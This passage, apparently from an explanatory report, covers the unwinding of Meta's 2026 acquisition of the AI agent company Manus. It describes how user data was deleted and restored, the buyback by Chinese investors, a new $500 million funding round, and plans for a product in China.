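At the start of June, Meta cut Manus employees off from its internal data systems and stopped its own staff from using Manus for internal projects. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, cites an internal memo seen by Bloomberg that told employees to move existing projects to Meta's own tools. The memo said Meta was "sunsetting" Manus, but the instructions applied to Meta's staff, and Manus continued to serve its customers.

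Sacra says the operational split was complete by 11 June, but customers' data took until late August. In Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026), published on 11 August, the company announced that it would soon be independent again. It would delete everything that certain users had created since 29 December 2025, the day Meta took over. Those users had until the morning of 23 August, Singapore time, to make a backup. They then lost access for two days and could restore their files from 25 August. (China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) says they could make the backup on 23 August, which was actually when the period ended.)

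Manus deleted affected users' files and then let them put the files back, so the independent company kept a user's data from the Meta period only if that user chose to restore it. Manus said that regulations in "specific jurisdictions" required the deletion, but did not name the places or say how many people it affected. It did not charge these users during the backup period.

Manus formally resumed independent operation on 1 September. Xiao, Ji and Zhang Tao still lead it, according to 智东西's *超33亿元！Manus拿下国内Agent创企最大单笔融资，腾讯投了* (2026).

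### New money and a return to Beijing

Somebody also had to buy the company back. In June, Stan reported that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to do so. Reportify's *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* relayed a report by The Information of a different plan, in which early Chinese investors would pay $2 billion, the price Meta had paid.

The investors' plan seems to have gone ahead. A person close to the transaction told Lianhe Zaobao that Tencent, HSG and others had raised new money and bought the shares from Meta, which got its payment back. These investors had already made a profit by selling to Meta in December. The source called the deal a win for all sides, but neither Meta nor Butterfly Effect has published the price. The reports of a sale "at the original price" can't all be using the same figure, because Meta would have lost $500 million if it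 had paid $2.5 billion and sold for $2 billion.

On 8 October 2026, Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million from investors led by the private equity firm Boyu Capital and the venture firm IDG Capital. The reported $4 billion valuation includes the new money, so the existing business was valued at about $3.5 billion, a 75% gain for anyone who had bought in at $2 billion during the summer.

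According to the source, all of the new money goes to the company rather than the buyback, and Chinese capital now dominates the ownership. Benchmark is not among the investors the company named. Manus therefore looks more clearly Chinese under American investment rules than it did when Benchmark bought its stake, and another large American investment would be harder to justify.

The new investors are paying less per dollar of revenue than Meta did, which suggests some caution. DoNews asks whether sales can keep growing without Meta's advertising software, and whether a company without its own foundation model can compete with both the large AI companies and free agents that anyone can run.

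Lianhe Zaobao reports that the Chinese authorities have lifted the travel limits on Xiao and Ji. Xiao has since travelled between China and Singapore, where the company has its overseas headquarters, and he was in Singapore when Manus 2.0 came out on 28 September. He said more than a thousand people sent in résumés in one day after the release. The new jobs in Beijing range from building the harness to persuading users to pay.

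Some of the new staff will work on a version for China, which the company abandoned when it left the country in July 2025. Manus 2.0 is only for users abroad, but the company says it is "forming a team" for a domestic product, according to 智东西's *Manus 2.0突然发布！挑战Meta Muse* (2026). 江西商报's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资* (2026) reports that the company is also working with Chinese model makers, which it would have to do if American suppliers still exclude China. The product will face strong competition from WorkBuddy, an office agent for the Chinese market that already has more than 20 million visits a month. WorkBuddy's maker, Tencent, is one of the investors that bought Manus back.
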